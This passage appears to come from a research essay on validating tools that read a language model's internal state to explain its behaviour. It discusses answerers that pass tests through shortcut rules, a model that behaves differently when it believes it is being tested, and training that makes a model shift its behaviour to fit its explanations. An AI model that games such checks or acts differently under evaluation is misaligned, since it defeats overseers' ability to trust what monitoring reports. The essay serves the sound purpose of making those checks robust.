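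Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide more direct evidence that a model can use its own state. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original answers and penalised any change in those answers, but the answers still drifted a little. On exam questions with hints, when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training label described the old one. They also copied activations from one prompt to another at many positions. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better.

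The explanations still followed the model's behaviour when a random 30% of the training labels were wrong, but not when 40% were. Failed edits also produce wrong labels, but these cluster where the tester misunderstands the target model, so an answerer could learn the tester's mistakes.

A model can use its own state to predict an effect without reporting a belief. For example, it may correctly say that removing the lettered options would change its answer. This could be because it believes lettered questions are tests and behaves differently in tests, or because the letters affect its choice directly. The correct label is "yes" in both cases, so training on such labels does not reward the model for distinguishing them. Karvonen and colleagues add that researchers often read activations after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention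 to deceive.

When the answerer and the target are the same model, training can also change the behavior that the answers describe. On two of the four datasets where Hase and Potts used freely written edits, a simulator that never saw the reasoning also got better at predicting the model's answers, so those answers had become easier to predict. They also warn that too large a reward for helpful reasoning can make the model follow cues more often. In effect, the model can pass the test by changing its behavior to match its explanation. Training a separate answerer avoids this if the target model's weights stay fixed.

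### Holding out whole families of edits

Training answerers on one family of edits makes that family much less useful as a test. Suppose that answerers which read the predictor's state pass 90% of the edits that move a photograph from the lens to the wall, and other answerers pass 5%. A pass then makes the odds that an answerer reads the state 18 times higher. After training on such edits, an answerer can pass by using the rule "say blocked if the plan puts anything on the lens". If both kinds of answerer now pass 90% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds. Testing with new photographs and new robbers doesn't help, because the rule works on them too.

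*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) points out that, in models of physical systems, functions that agree throughout the training range can differ outside it, and more data from inside the range cannot show which one a model has learned. The repaired evaluation-awareness probe's score has this weakness because it comes from a random split, which draws the test examples from the same range as the training examples.

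A family is best defined as a set of edits that one simple rule could solve. Covering the lens with a photograph, a cloth or paint is one family, and exploiting the camera's software is another. To hold out a family, the tester keeps all of it out of training, including its paraphrases and the fact-preserving edits made from the same scenarios. Having a different person or model write the held-out edits also helps, because an answerer can learn a writer's habits. The weak results on cues that argue against an option suggest treating edits that push towards an option and edits that push against it as separate families.

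The conclusion a tester can draw depends more on the number of families than on the number of pairs. If an answerer passes *k* held-out families drawn at random from a larger collection, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail less than 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) of that collection. This bound is 45% for five families and 26% for ten, even with thousands of pairs in each. It also assumes a random draw, which the families a tester happens to think of are not.

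The hint tests in the CHIVE study come closest to this standard because nobody planted hints in the training data. But that data came largely from real conversations, in which users state opinions. If an investigator deleted one of those opinions, the edit would have been much like those in the disputes test, so training and testing may be less separate than they seem.

A family of tests also stops being an independent check once developers use it to choose between answerers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends building a good evaluation first and then looking for training tasks that improve the oracle's score on it. This is a sensible way to develop an oracle, but each choice fits the oracle more closely to that evaluation, even if none of the evaluation's items enter the training data. The tester therefore needs another family that nobody consults until the oracle is finished.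 If the oracle fails on that family and the developers go back to fix the problem, the tester needs a new family for the next version.
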